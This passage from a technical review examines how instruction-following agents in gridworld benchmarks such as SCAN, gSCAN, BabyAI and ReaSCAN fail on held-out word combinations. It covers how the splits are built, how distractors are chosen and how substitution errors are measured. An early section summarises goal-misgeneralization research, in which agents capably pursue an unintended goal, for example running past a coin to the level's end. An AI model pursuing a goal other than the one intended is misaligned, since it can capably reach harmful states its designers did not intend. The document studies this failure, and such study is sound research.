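# Held-out instruction splits in gridworlds as tests of whether agents fall back on familiar commands

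## Instruction-following agents in gridworlds and the combinations withheld from them

A gridworld is a simulated grid of square cells containing a few simple objects and an agent that moves one cell at a time. Researchers use gridworlds to train agents to follow written commands, then test how well the training carries over to commands the agent has never received. In a typical test, the agent has learned to walk to "the yellow circle" and "the blue square", among many other things, but no training command has contained the phrase "yellow square". The researchers then put a yellow square and a blue square on the grid and tell the agent to walk to the yellow square, but it walks directly to the blue one and stops there.

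An agent of this kind is instruction-conditioned, meaning that its policy, the function that maps its observations to its next action, also takes the command as input. One trained network can therefore pursue many goals, and the command is supposed to determine which one. The walk to the blue square suggests that sometimes it doesn't, and that the network pursued an old goal in response to a new command.

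"Yellow square" is a held-out combination here because "yellow" and "square" each appear in training, but never together. To withhold a combination, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set and put every example of the combination in the test set. This is called a compositional split. As a control, they normally also use a random split, whose test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. An agent that also fails on the random split has not learned the task, so its failures on yellow squares are not evidence about how it handles new combinations.

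An agent can fail a compositional split through familiar-command substitution, where it correctly executes a command that was common in training and differs from the given one in a single part. It can also guess, picking the correct object from the candidates about as often as it would by chance. Or it can produce actions that don't carry out any command.

### Goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers also separate competent errors from incompetent ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent, in conditions unlike its training, still acts capably but earns low reward because it appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one, as opposed to a failure of capability generalization, in which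 the agent does nothing sensible. The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random positions, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the yellow-square case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding trials where the route to the gem ran through the line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Training had not settled which feature counted, so they call this misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines. A command such as "yellow square" removes much of this ambiguity because it names both features,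 so an agent that goes to the blue square has chosen the wrong object.

What does it mean to say that an agent "acts capably" towards a wrong goal? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

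One definition of goal misgeneralization compares two models of a policy's behaviour. The agent model treats the behaviour as the pursuit of some reward $R$, with a prior $\eta_{\rm agt}$ over possible rewards. The device model treats it as the output of a "device" $d$, a policy that optimizes nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization requires low test reward and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average, meaning that the agent model gives the trajectory $\tau$ a higher probability. In a small gridworld test of the definition, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be and 0.0674 for one that got stuck once its starting point changed.

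They acknowledge that the method's sums quickly become intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down. The method is easier to apply in gridworlds with commands, because the plausible alternative goals are mostly the other commands in the training set, and a researcher can often see which of them the agent has carried out.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) dropped the restriction to reinforcement learning, so its definition covers the many agents in gridworld benchmarks that learn from demonstrations and never receive a reward. The broader definition also adds the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that it could be made to perform the task well with little tuning compared with learning from scratch. The model's behaviour must be viewable as solving some other task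 well, but the network need not represent that goal internally.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot just as well and accumulated negative reward. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck was the less damaging failure, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

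The walk to the blue square may not belong under this heading, because the agent may merely have failed to understand a phrase, which sounds like a missing capability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that capability and goal are hard to separate in goal-conditioned agents, since evaluating a proposed target already requires some understanding of whether and how the agent can reach it. They are even harder to separate in an instruction-conditioned agent, because only the command specifies the goal. The most sensible reading is probably that the agent misunderstood the command and therefore pursued the wrong goal.

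Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent risks only accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of reward. Improving the environment model would probably make this agent less clumsy, but could also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The usual remedies for poor generalization may therefore fail to fix this problem or even make it worse.

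*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines goal misspecification as choosing a bad objective, and notes that misgeneralization can occur even when designers specify the goal perfectly. The gridworld tests largely rule out misspecification because the demonstrations are correct and the command means what it appears to mean.

An agent that stops at the wrong square on a six-by-six grid is worth studying because such errors can be counted, even though they harm nobody. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and that such examples give little evidence of how likely it is in practice. They ask for systematic estimates of how often a feature that stayed fixed throughout training causes goal misgeneralization when it varies at test time. The absence of "yellow square" from the training commands is one such feature,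 and a compositional split varies it over many examples while leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

### SCAN, the text-only predecessor

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the first of these tests, SCAN, which had no grid. It consists of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct action sequence, drawn from 6 action symbols. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. "Twice" repeats whatever it modifies, and "after" means that the second part of the command is carried out first. A network reads the command and outputs the actions, much as a translation system turns one sentence into another.

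On a random split, with 80% of the commands in the training set, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. Another split withheld every combination containing "jump". The training set included many repetitions of "jump" on its own, along with "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. On the withheld commands, such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right.

The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the left-turn action also occurs in the sequences for other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen it in several contexts, whereas the jump action occurred only with the bare command "jump". Familiar words can therefore differ greatly in what training has shown about how they combine, which matters for every later split. Loula, Baroni and Lake continued the series in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), with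 splits that recombine familiar words (one of them withholds "around right"), and their results strengthened the original conclusions.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Jump to better conclusions* that a network can translate SCAN commands more or less phrase by phrase, without keeping track of what it has already produced. When they cut the connections that feed a network's earlier outputs back into it, the networks still scored 100% on the random split. They then reversed the task, so that networks had to recover a command from its actions. One network without these connections scored only 51.2% on the random split, against 99.8% for its intact counterpart. A high score on SCAN is thus weak evidence of generalization in any interesting sense.

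SCAN is also limited because it has no environment. The correct output for "walk left" is always the same two symbols, and there are no objects for the agent to confuse with one another.

### gSCAN

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced grounded SCAN, or gSCAN. The benchmark keeps the features that made SCAN useful: commands from a small grammar, action sequences as answers, and combinations deliberately withheld from the training set. It adds a scene, which requires grounding, the linking of a phrase to the thing or action it denotes in the current situation. The same words can therefore require different actions in different scenes. For example, "the small circle" in one scene can be exactly the same size as "the big circle" in another.

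The grid measures 6 by 6 cells, or 12 by 12 for a separate test of long action sequences. Objects come in four colours (red, green, blue and yellow), three shapes (circle, square and cylinder) and four sizes. The agent gets a symbolic code for each cell that records the colour, shape and size of any object there, plus its own position and heading. It does not get a picture of the grid. Its six action symbols are walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right.

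A command consists of a verb, a description of an object and sometimes an adverb, as in "push the small red square cautiously". Much of the difficulty lies in what these words do to the action sequence:

- Pushing or pulling moves an object as far as it will go, until a wall or another object stops it. Objects of sizes 1 and 2 are light and take one push per cell, while sizes 3 and 4 are heavy and take two.
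- "Cautiously" makes the agent look both ways before each step, and "while spinning" makes it turn a full circle.
- "Hesitantly" inserts a stay after each step, and "while zigzagging" makes the agent alternate between horizontal and vertical moves on its way to a diagonal target.

The agent learns from a main training set of 367,933 demonstrations, each pairing a command and a scene with the correct action sequence. The baseline network encodes the initial scene and then generates the whole sequence, so it cannot detect partway through that the agent has walked past its target.

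Exactly one object in each scene, the target, fits the command, and all the others are distractors. If the command contains a size word, the scene also includes a distractor that matches the rest of the description but differs in size. Otherwise the agent could ignore that word and still find the target.

The yellow square of the opening example comes from this benchmark. According to Ruis and colleagues' dataset statistics, a yellow square is the target in 16,725 training examples, but it is described only as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". In 16,630 examples, the target is a blue square and the command includes its colour. The agent therefore has ample practice in walking to yellow squares, but never in response to the words "yellow square". This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the agent meets Shah and colleagues' condition of being capable of the goal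 it fails to pursue.

### BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform in which the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in the direction it faces, and walls and closed doors block its view, so it may have to search for the object that the command describes. At each step it receives this view and the command, then chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) or done.

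The agent receives commands to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. The objects are balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. Connectors such as "then" and "after you" join commands, which brings the number of possible instructions to about $2.48 \times 10^{19}$. Many of these instructions omit necessary steps. For example, an agent told to open a locked door may first have to find the key.

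A mission pairs an instruction with a starting layout, and a level is a distribution of missions. The original platform has 19 levels, ranging from a room with a single object to mazes of nine rooms. A scripted bot supplies demonstrations for every level. Agents can also learn by reinforcement, receiving a reward only when they complete the mission.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues designed BabyAI to measure how much training an agent needs, not to test it on withheld combinations. In the easiest level, the room contains only the target, so an agent can succeed without reading the command. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025), in *FOSSIL*, point out a more general problem. The original generator places objects first and then picks a mission to suit them, so it cannot guarantee that every mission in a level requires the skill the level is meant to test. Their modified version, BabyAI-XGen,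 chooses the mission first and builds the scene around it, so a researcher can keep a particular pairing of colour and shape out of training.

### Exact match and success rate

The usual measure in gSCAN is exact match, the share of test examples in which the whole predicted action sequence is correct. In the demonstrations the agent always travels horizontally before vertically, but Ruis and colleagues accept either order at test time. BabyAI instead uses the success rate, the share of missions that the agent completes within a limit on the number of steps. A program called the verifier checks whether the agent has achieved what the instruction asks, so a detour doesn't count as a failure if the agent arrives in time, and any red door satisfies "go to a red door". *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) lists a second measure for the platform, the number of demonstrations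 or episodes that training requires.

Exact match is stricter than success rate, but neither metric distinguishes an agent that follows the wrong command from one that acts aimlessly. Suppose the agent faces east, with a yellow square two cells east and one cell south of it, and a blue square two cells east and one cell north. The correct answer to "walk to the yellow square" is walk, walk, turn right, walk. If the agent produces walk, walk, turn left, walk, three of its four symbols are right and it reaches the blue square. Exact match gives this sequence zero, the same score as a string of aimless turns. Similarly, under success rate, a BabyAI agent that fetches the wrong box and stops fails its mission, as does one that circles in a corner until the steps run out. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at where the agent went and ask which command, if any, would have sent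 it there.

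## How a split is built and how a familiar-command error is recognised

The training set and the objects in the scene determine which commands could have sent an agent to the wrong square. Researchers choose both when they build the split, so its construction limits what anyone can learn from a failure. The steps for building a split are much the same in gSCAN and its harder successor, ReaSCAN (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021).

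### From a grammar to a test set

First, a program generates commands from a grammar. A gSCAN-style command has one of three verbs, one of four adverbs or none, an optional size word ("small" or "big"), one of four colours or none, and one of three shapes. That makes 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 675 commands, the number Wu and colleagues give for the simplest level of ReaSCAN.

The program then generates many scenes for each command. In gSCAN it goes through every combination of target object, direction and distance from the agent that fits the command ("the yellow square" can be any of four sizes). For each combination, it samples matching positions and adds distractors. The agent sees each training command in an average of 177 scenes.

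Next, the researchers choose a combination and remove all its examples from the training set. Only 45 of the 675 commands contain both "yellow" and "square", and 45 contain both "pull" and "while spinning", so removing either combination leaves most of the commands in place.

The fourth step is to check that every part of the combination is still common in training, because otherwise a failure might only show that the agent never learned the word. Ruis and colleagues report 68,700 training examples with "pull" and 66,229 with "while spinning". The yellow square is the target in only about half as many training examples as the blue square, because the split removed every example that named the yellow square's colour.

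SCAN's "jump" split doesn't fully pass this check because, as *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) points out, "jump" appears in training only on its own.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) divides the gap between training and test into three sources: shifts in the individual parts of the instructions, in how those parts combine, and in the relation between context and action. On this analysis, seeing every part, even frequently, isn't enough if training doesn't cover the dependencies between parts that determine the right action. Counting how often "pull" and "while spinning" appear in training can rule out the first source, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have learned how spinning and pulling interact.

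The last step is to test the trained agent on the removed examples and on a random split. In gSCAN, every command in the random split also occurs in training, and only the scenes are new. A high score there means that the agent can carry out familiar commands in unfamiliar scenes. All the gSCAN splits except the one for long action sequences share one training set. This saves computation, but it means that several combinations are missing from training at once.

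The procedure is easy to reuse. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used the ReaSCAN generator to build new colour and size splits with 200 scenes per command. Both splits shared a training set of 76,102 examples. The test sets had 7,195 examples for the withheld colour combination and 7,227 for the withheld size combination.

### Phrases, objects and pairings

The gSCAN splits withhold different kinds of thing, even when their names are similar. The yellow-square split withholds the phrase "yellow square" from the training commands, although yellow squares are still targets in training.

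In the red-square split, red squares appear in the training scenes but are never the target. The phrase "red square" is therefore missing from the training commands too, although many of the test commands don't use it. "Walk to the square" is a familiar command, and the only new thing is that the target square is red. Because a red square is never the right answer in training, an agent could mistakenly learn to avoid red squares. A failure here may thus reflect that habit as well as an inability to combine "red" with "square".

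A third kind of split withholds a pairing of a verb and an adverb. The agent has practised pulling and spinning, and *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that it has also seen spinning combined with pushing, but it has never seen spinning combined with pulling. Finding the object should be no harder than usual, but the agent must then produce an unfamiliar sequence of actions to reach and move it. *Think before you act* (2020) extends this distinction to the whole gSCAN benchmark, treating each split as a test of either identifying the target or navigating.

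| Split | Withheld from training | What training still contains |
|---|---|---|
| A: Random | Nothing systematic | Every test command, in other scenes |
| B: Yellow squares | Yellow squares described by colour and shape | Yellow squares as targets, described without their colour |
| C: Red squares | Red squares as targets | Red squares in the background; other red targets and other square targets |
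| D: Novel direction | Targets to the south-west of the agent | Targets in every other direction |
| E: Relativity | Circles of size 2 described as "small" | The same circles described in other ways, such as "green circle" or "big circle" (29,966 examples) |
| F: Class inference | Pushing squares of size 3, which are heavy and need two pushes per cell | Pulling those squares (7,656 examples); pushing circles and cylinders of that size (32,738) |
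| G: Adverb from few examples | All but a handful of examples with "cautiously" (1, 5, 10 or 50 remain) | The other three adverbs |
| H: Adverb to verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | Each of the two with other partners |
| I: Length | Action sequences longer than 15 symbols, up to 47 | All commands, in scenes that need 15 symbols or fewer |

Papers don't always use the same letter for the same split, so it helps to check the letters before comparing results. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) uses B for the novel direction split, which is D in the original gSCAN paper.

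### What a distractor can reveal

If the command is "walk to the yellow square" and the only other object is a red cylinder, an agent can succeed by understanding either "yellow" or "square" alone. If it walks to the cylinder, the error doesn't show which word caused it. If a blue square and a yellow circle replace the cylinder, an agent that walks to the blue square has matched the shape but not the colour, and one that walks to the yellow circle has done the reverse. Each of these distractors is the target of a familiar command, so without them familiar-command substitution cannot occur, even if the agent is strongly disposed to it.

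gSCAN leaves this largely to chance. If the command names only a shape, the scene contains one distractor. If it names a colour and a shape, the program creates one object for each of the eleven other pairings of colour and shape and keeps five of them at random. If it includes a size word, objects come in pairs of different sizes, and the scene contains twelve in all.

Wu and colleagues object that the chance rate varies with the phrase. An agent that chose an object at random and navigated to it perfectly would succeed 50% of the time on "the square", 16.67% on "the red square" and 8.33% on "the small red square". A success rate averaged over all three kinds of phrase is therefore hard to compare with any single chance rate.

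They also found that the colour and shape words are both necessary in only 62.7% of the yellow-square tests. In 25.2% the colour is enough to find the target, in 10.6% the shape is enough, and in 1.4% either word alone is enough. In the red-square tests, both are necessary in 62.5%. So more than a third of the examples in each split can be solved without combining the two words, even though the splits are meant to test that combination.

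These figures follow almost exactly from the way gSCAN picks its distractors. When five of the eleven other pairings appear, there is a 27% chance that none of them is yellow and a 12% chance that none is a square. Allowing for the overlap, both words should be necessary in about 62% of scenes. The same arithmetic gives the score of an agent that understands only one of the words, at least for commands without a size word. An agent that ignored "square" and picked at random among the yellow objects would reach the target about 61% of the time, and one that ignored "yellow" and picked at random among the squares would reach it about 48% of the time.

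An agent could score around 50% on such commands, three times the official chance rate, without ever combining a colour with a shape. The chance rate is the right comparison for an agent that understands nothing, but such an agent is rarely the most interesting alternative.

Another criticism is that gSCAN commands can be understood without their word order. Someone given the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" in random order can still work out what to do, because each word can play only one role. A network could therefore treat a command as an unordered collection of words. The older SCAN commands don't have this weakness, since "walk twice and jump thrice" loses its meaning when scrambled. This makes gSCAN a weak test of whether an agent understands sentence structure, though it matters less for the yellow-square test, which is about combining two attributes of one object.

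Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) dealt with a related problem in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* when they added commands such as "walk to a blue square next to a red circle". An agent could ignore "next to a red circle" if the scene contained only one blue square, so they added distractors with the same size, shape and colour as the target, placed so that only the stated relation identifies the target.

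### Distractors chosen to match misreadings

ReaSCAN keeps gSCAN's six-by-six grid and its actions, but lengthens the commands with relative clauses. For example, the agent might be told to walk to the green square that is in the same row as the small red circle and in the same column as the blue cylinder. The relations are same row, same column, same colour, same shape, same size and "inside of", which always refers to a box.

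Wu and colleagues choose most of the distractors to suit the command:

- An attribute-based distractor comes from changing one size, colour or shape word in the command and adding objects that make the altered command plausible. If the agent misreads that word, it has somewhere wrong to go.
- An isomorphism-based distractor comes from swapping attributes between two objects in the command. In the example above, the swap would give a small blue circle and a red cylinder. An agent that treats the command as an unordered collection of words cannot tell the two versions apart.
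- A relation-based distractor satisfies one clause but not the other, such as a green square in the right row and the wrong column. It catches an agent that stops reading after the first clause or skips it.

When none of these applies, the program adds random objects. If the command contains a size word, the program also gives the scene exactly two sizes, so that "small" is unambiguous.

With this many near-misses in a scene, a second object may fit the command by accident. To prevent this, the program represents the scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It represents the command as a smaller graph and checks that this smaller graph matches the scene in only one way. If there are several possible targets, the program discards the scene and generates another.

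The coverage is still incomplete. Wu and colleagues estimate that a two-clause command could need more than 600 distractors to cover every possible misreading, but their scenes hold at most 16 objects. They sample relation-based distractors exhaustively but include attribute-based ones in only about 60% of the two-clause examples. For the yellow-square test, however, their design guarantees that each scene contains both squares that aren't yellow and yellow objects that aren't squares, which gSCAN left to chance.

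Wu and colleagues generated two sets of two-clause commands, one with random distractors and one with chosen ones, and trained a separate network on each. Both networks were adapted from the gSCAN baseline and were LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time. Exact match was 89.8% with random distractors and 52.8% with chosen ones. Both figures come from random splits, so no combination was missing from training, and the 37-point drop comes only from which objects were in the scenes.

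The size of the drop is only a rough figure. The 52.8% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The same type of network reached 73.2% on two-clause commands with chosen distractors when its training set also included simpler commands. A second network, which represents the scene as a graph of objects, fell only from 98.0% to 96.9%. Still, the LSTM's 89.8% evidently did not show that it understood two-clause commands, because misunderstanding them seldom caused an error when the distractors were random.

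Even in a carefully designed scene, an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the command. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, found that when an object stands in the top left corner of a box, ReaSCAN encodes the cell by adding the two objects' codes, so the network cannot tell which colour or size belongs to which object.

### Substitution, guessing and breakdown

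Once the scenes contain suitable distractors, a researcher can sort the failures, first listing the command's neighbours, meaning the training commands that differ from it in a single part. For "walk to the yellow square" in gSCAN, changing the colour gives "blue square" and "green square", and changing the shape gives "yellow circle" and "yellow cylinder". "Red square" is not a neighbour, because the training set also lacks red squares as targets. Changing the verb or adding an adverb gives no neighbours, because the training set has no commands containing "yellow square".

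The researcher then works out the correct action sequences for each neighbour in the test scene and checks whether the agent's output is among them. If it is, the failure is a candidate for familiar-command substitution. Across all failures, this gives a substitution rate:

$$S=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y_i\in\bigcup_{c'\in N(c_i)}E(c',s_i)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the set of failures, $\hat y_i$ is the agent's output for command $c_i$ in scene $s_i$, and $N(c_i)$ is the set of neighbours of $c_i$. $E(c',s_i)$ is the set of action sequences that correctly execute the neighbour $c'$ in scene $s_i$. This set is empty if $c'$ doesn't pick out exactly one object. The bracket equals 1 if the output is in any of these sets and 0 otherwise, so $S$ is the share of failures in which the agent correctly executes a neighbour.

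This share means little by itself, because an agent that guesses will sometimes land on a neighbour's target. For errors about which object to approach, the natural comparison is an agent that picks uniformly among the wrong objects and navigates correctly:

$$S_0=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\frac{n_i}{m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of wrong objects in the scene and $n_i$ is the number of them that some neighbour picks out. Substitution predicts that $S$ is well above $S_0$, and guessing predicts that they are about equal.

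In an invented example, an agent fails 60 times on "walk to the yellow square", always in scenes with five wrong objects: a blue square, a yellow circle and three objects that match neither word. If it chose among these objects uniformly at random, it would go to each one 12 times.

| Where the agent ends (invented figures) | Failures | Expected from uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 45 | 12 |
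| Yellow circle | 9 | 12 |
| The three other objects together | 6 | 36 |

The substitution rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%, against an expected 40%. Of the two neighbours, the blue square accounts for 45 failures, more than ten standard deviations above the 12 expected under uniform choice, and the yellow circle accounts for 9, slightly fewer than expected. This agent mostly goes to an object with the right shape but the wrong colour. The overall rate doesn't show this, so it is best to report the count for each destination as well.

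The table is also consistent with an agent that ignores the word "yellow" and chooses at random between the two squares. All its failures would end at the blue square, but it would reach the yellow square about equally often, giving about 45 successes alongside the 45 failures. An agent that treats "yellow square" as "blue square" would hardly ever succeed, so the number of successes helps distinguish the two explanations, even though the formula leaves it out. Adding a green square would also help, since an agent that ignores colour would divide its errors between the blue and green squares.

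This example also shows why it takes many trials to identify guessing. A single walk to the blue square looks the same whether the agent followed a familiar command or picked an object at random. Breakdown is easier to identify in a single trial, because the output doesn't carry out any command that the grammar can produce. The agent might turn on the spot until the sequence ends, or stop in an empty cell. A few failures fit none of these categories, such as a correct walk to an object that shares neither word with the command. These count as guessing if they are about as common as uniform choice predicts.

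Verb and adverb errors are better compared with the output of a program that chooses actions at random. Uniform choice among the wrong objects does not apply, because the agent can choose the right object and still execute a neighbouring command. For example, it may be told to "pull the red circle while spinning" and pull the red circle without spinning. Wu and colleagues tested a random program that always produced sequences of the correct length, and it matched the right answer in less than 0.2% of cases. An agent acting at random would therefore very rarely execute a neighbouring command, unless the sequence is very short.

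Exact execution is a demanding standard, and researchers have mostly used quicker checks. Ruis and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that show which grid cells the network draws on most as it generates actions. Qiu and colleagues compared the agent's final position with the target's. Sikarwar and colleagues criticize both methods. In the red-square split, attention was on the correct target in about half of the failures, so it is a poor guide to where the agent will go. The final position depends on both choosing the target and reaching it, so a wrong position doesn't show which of the two failed. The agent can also end up far from the target's original cell after a correct push or pull.

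They propose two better ways to find the source of an error. One is to train a simple classifier to predict the target's location from the network's internal representation of the command and scene. The other is to append the number of the target's cell to the command in both training and testing. With this number added, their network scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN split, which strongly suggests that its errors on those splits without the number came from choosing the target rather than from walking to it.

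Sikarwar and colleagues also tested for substitution more directly. They rewrote each test command as the familiar command they suspected the network was following, gave the network both versions in the same scene, and compared the outputs. For one set of commands with nested clauses, the outputs agreed 93% of the time. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the network could execute the familiar commands, but its answers to the rewritten commands were correct 99% of the time. Researchers must suspect a particular familiar command before they can use this test, whereas the substitution rate covers all the neighbours at once. However, the test works even when the network executes the familiar command badly.

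### Familiar commands and frequent commands

Even if an agent told to find a yellow square does follow the command for a blue one, the substitution rate can't show that it falls back on whatever was most common in training. The agent might go to the blue square because "blue square" was a common command, because the network represents shape more reliably than colour, or because blue is close to yellow in its internal representation.

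Separating these explanations requires neighbours that differ in how often they occur in training. In gSCAN they barely differ, because the generator treats colours and shapes alike. Ruis and colleagues count 16,816 training examples that name a red circle by its colour, almost the same number as for blue squares. Any preference among neighbours with such similar counts must have a cause other than frequency.

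The counts in ReaSCAN are less even. Wu and colleagues report 90,693 training examples with phrases such as "blue square" and 52,820 with phrases such as "yellow cylinder". This difference doesn't help much in testing whether agents fall back on familiar commands, because the two phrases also differ in which word of the held-out phrase they change. If an agent preferred the blue square, the reason could be frequency or a weak grasp of colour. The gap is probably in part a side effect of another split, which removes every "small cylinder" from the same training set.

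No gridworld study appears to have deliberately varied the number of training examples of the neighbouring commands. Split G of gSCAN varies the number of examples with "cautiously", but that is the withheld word. Qiu and colleagues trained on progressively smaller portions of the gSCAN data, and performance on most splits fell considerably once less than about 40% of the data remained. Shrinking the data this way reduces the total number of examples but leaves the proportions between commands roughly unchanged.

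In the missing experiment, one agent would train on ten times as many blue squares as green ones, and another on the reverse, with "yellow square" withheld from both. Both would then face the same scenes, each containing a yellow, a blue and a green square. Frequency would be the likely cause if the first agent's errors went mostly to the blue square and the second's mostly to the green one, but not if both agents' errors favoured the same colour.

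The closest evidence comes from outside gridworlds. *Only-IF* (2024) reports experiments in which models learned from a million examples spread unevenly across instructions. With 10,000 or more different instructions, the unevenness made little difference to performance on unseen tasks. With only 1,000, accuracy dropped sharply once the distribution became too uneven. gSCAN's few hundred commands are closer to 1,000, which is some reason to expect frequency to matter there, although we can't tell from a drop in accuracy which instruction a model follows when it fails.

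## Errors in choosing the object: colour, shape and size

The gSCAN splits for yellow squares, red squares and relative size mainly test whether the agent goes to the right object. Most of what is known about how agents fail these splits comes from the baseline network that Ruis and colleagues published with the benchmark. They broke down some of its scores by the wording of the command and checked which objects it attended to when it failed.

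### The baseline network

The baseline has three parts. The command encoder is an LSTM that reads the command in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The scene encoder is a convolutional network that computes 150 features for each cell from the cell and its surroundings, using windows 1, 5 and 7 cells wide. The decoder, another LSTM, generates the actions one at a time.

Before each action, the decoder computes a summary of the command and uses it to decide how much attention to give each cell. At step $j$, the attention on cell $k$ is

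$$\alpha^s_{jk}=\frac{\exp(e^s_{jk})}{\sum_{l}\exp(e^s_{jl})},\qquad e^s_{jk}=v_s^{\top}\tanh\!\big(W_s[h^d_{j-1};\,c^c_j;\,h^s_k]\big)$$

where $c^c_j$ is the summary, a weighted average of the word vectors. $h^d_{j-1}$ is the decoder's state after the previous action, $h^s_k$ holds the features of cell $k$, and the network learns $W_s$ and $v_s$ in training. The decoder receives the average of all the cells' features, weighted by $\alpha^s_{jk}$.

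The scene encoder has no access to the command, so the network first matches words to objects in this formula. The formula doesn't require the network to build the score for a yellow square from separate scores for "yellow" and "square". Training only pushes the network to give suitable scores for the combinations it meets, and a network can do that perfectly while giving a yellow square almost any score for the words "yellow square".

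Ruis and colleagues trained three networks to predict the next action in the demonstrations. Each was trained for 200,000 steps of 200 examples, or about 109 passes through the training set. Their average exact match was 97.7% on the random split, 55.0% on yellow squares, 23.5% on red squares and 35.0% on relative size.

### Yellow squares

The three networks behind the yellow-square average scored very differently. Their standard deviation is 39.4 points, compared with 0.2 on the random split. Ruis and colleagues don't list the individual scores, but three numbers between 0 and 100 can only have this average and spread if the best is at least 77% and the worst is at most about 27%. For example, scores of 10, 78 and 78 would fit, as would 27, 38 and 100.

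So at least one network handled most of the yellow squares correctly, and at least one failed on most of them. The random split doesn't reveal this difference, because all three networks do almost equally well there. They had the same architecture and training data, so the difference presumably comes from chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. The training data evidently allow more than one way of treating the phrase "yellow square".

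This also makes the average a poor basis for comparisons. With only three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval around 55% would cover the whole range from 0 to 100. Ruis and colleagues also trained the network with GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. That network scored 34.9% on yellow squares, with a standard deviation of 39.3, so the 20-point difference between the two averages is not evidence that GECA made things worse. Readers of later papers can easily miss this because some comparison tables, including the one in Sikarwar and colleagues, give the baseline's average without its standard deviation.

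Averaged over all steps, the agent's attention was highest on the target in 94% of episodes on the random split, but in only 0.08% of the yellow-square failures. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the network failed to identify the target, rather than finding it and then producing the wrong actions.

That conclusion is plausible, and it fits a later result from a different network. When Sikarwar and colleagues repeated their target-location test on gSCAN, their transformer scored 99.9% on yellow squares and 100% on red squares and relative size. But the attention figure can't distinguish substitution from guessing, because in either case the agent would attend to the wrong object it was heading for.

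Ruis and colleagues hypothesise that the network overfits the colourless phrases used for yellow squares in training, such as "the small square". For blue squares, by contrast, half of the training commands name the colour. A network could therefore learn that a command with a colour word never refers to a yellow square. This rule causes no errors in training, and the network has plenty of opportunity to learn it over more than a hundred passes through the data. At test time, however, the rule excludes the object that the command describes.

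If this hypothesis is right, the agent fails because it has ruled out the correct object, but that doesn't determine where it goes instead. It might go to the blue square, a yellow circle or any other object, so the hypothesis is compatible with both substitution and guessing. It also has to explain why at least one of the three networks mostly did not have this problem.

The GECA result doesn't settle the matter. According to Ruis and colleagues' dataset statistics, yellow squares were the target 10,936 times in the augmented training set, but never in a command that named their colour. The extra examples therefore lacked the commands that should have weakened the pattern. A better test would add a small number of "yellow square" commands and measure how quickly the failures disappear, though the combination would then no longer be entirely withheld.

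### Red squares

For red squares there is more to go on, because Ruis and colleagues report the scores separately for each way of describing the target.

| Description of the red square | Objects in the scene | Chance rate | Baseline (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red square" | 6 | 16.7% | 8.5% (0.9) |
| "small red square" | 12 | 8.3% | 13.1% (14.1) |
| "big red square" | 12 | 8.3% | 11.0% (10.3) |
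| "square" | 2 | 50% | 52.9% (36.8) |
| "small square" | 12 | 8.3% | 27.1% (41.4) |
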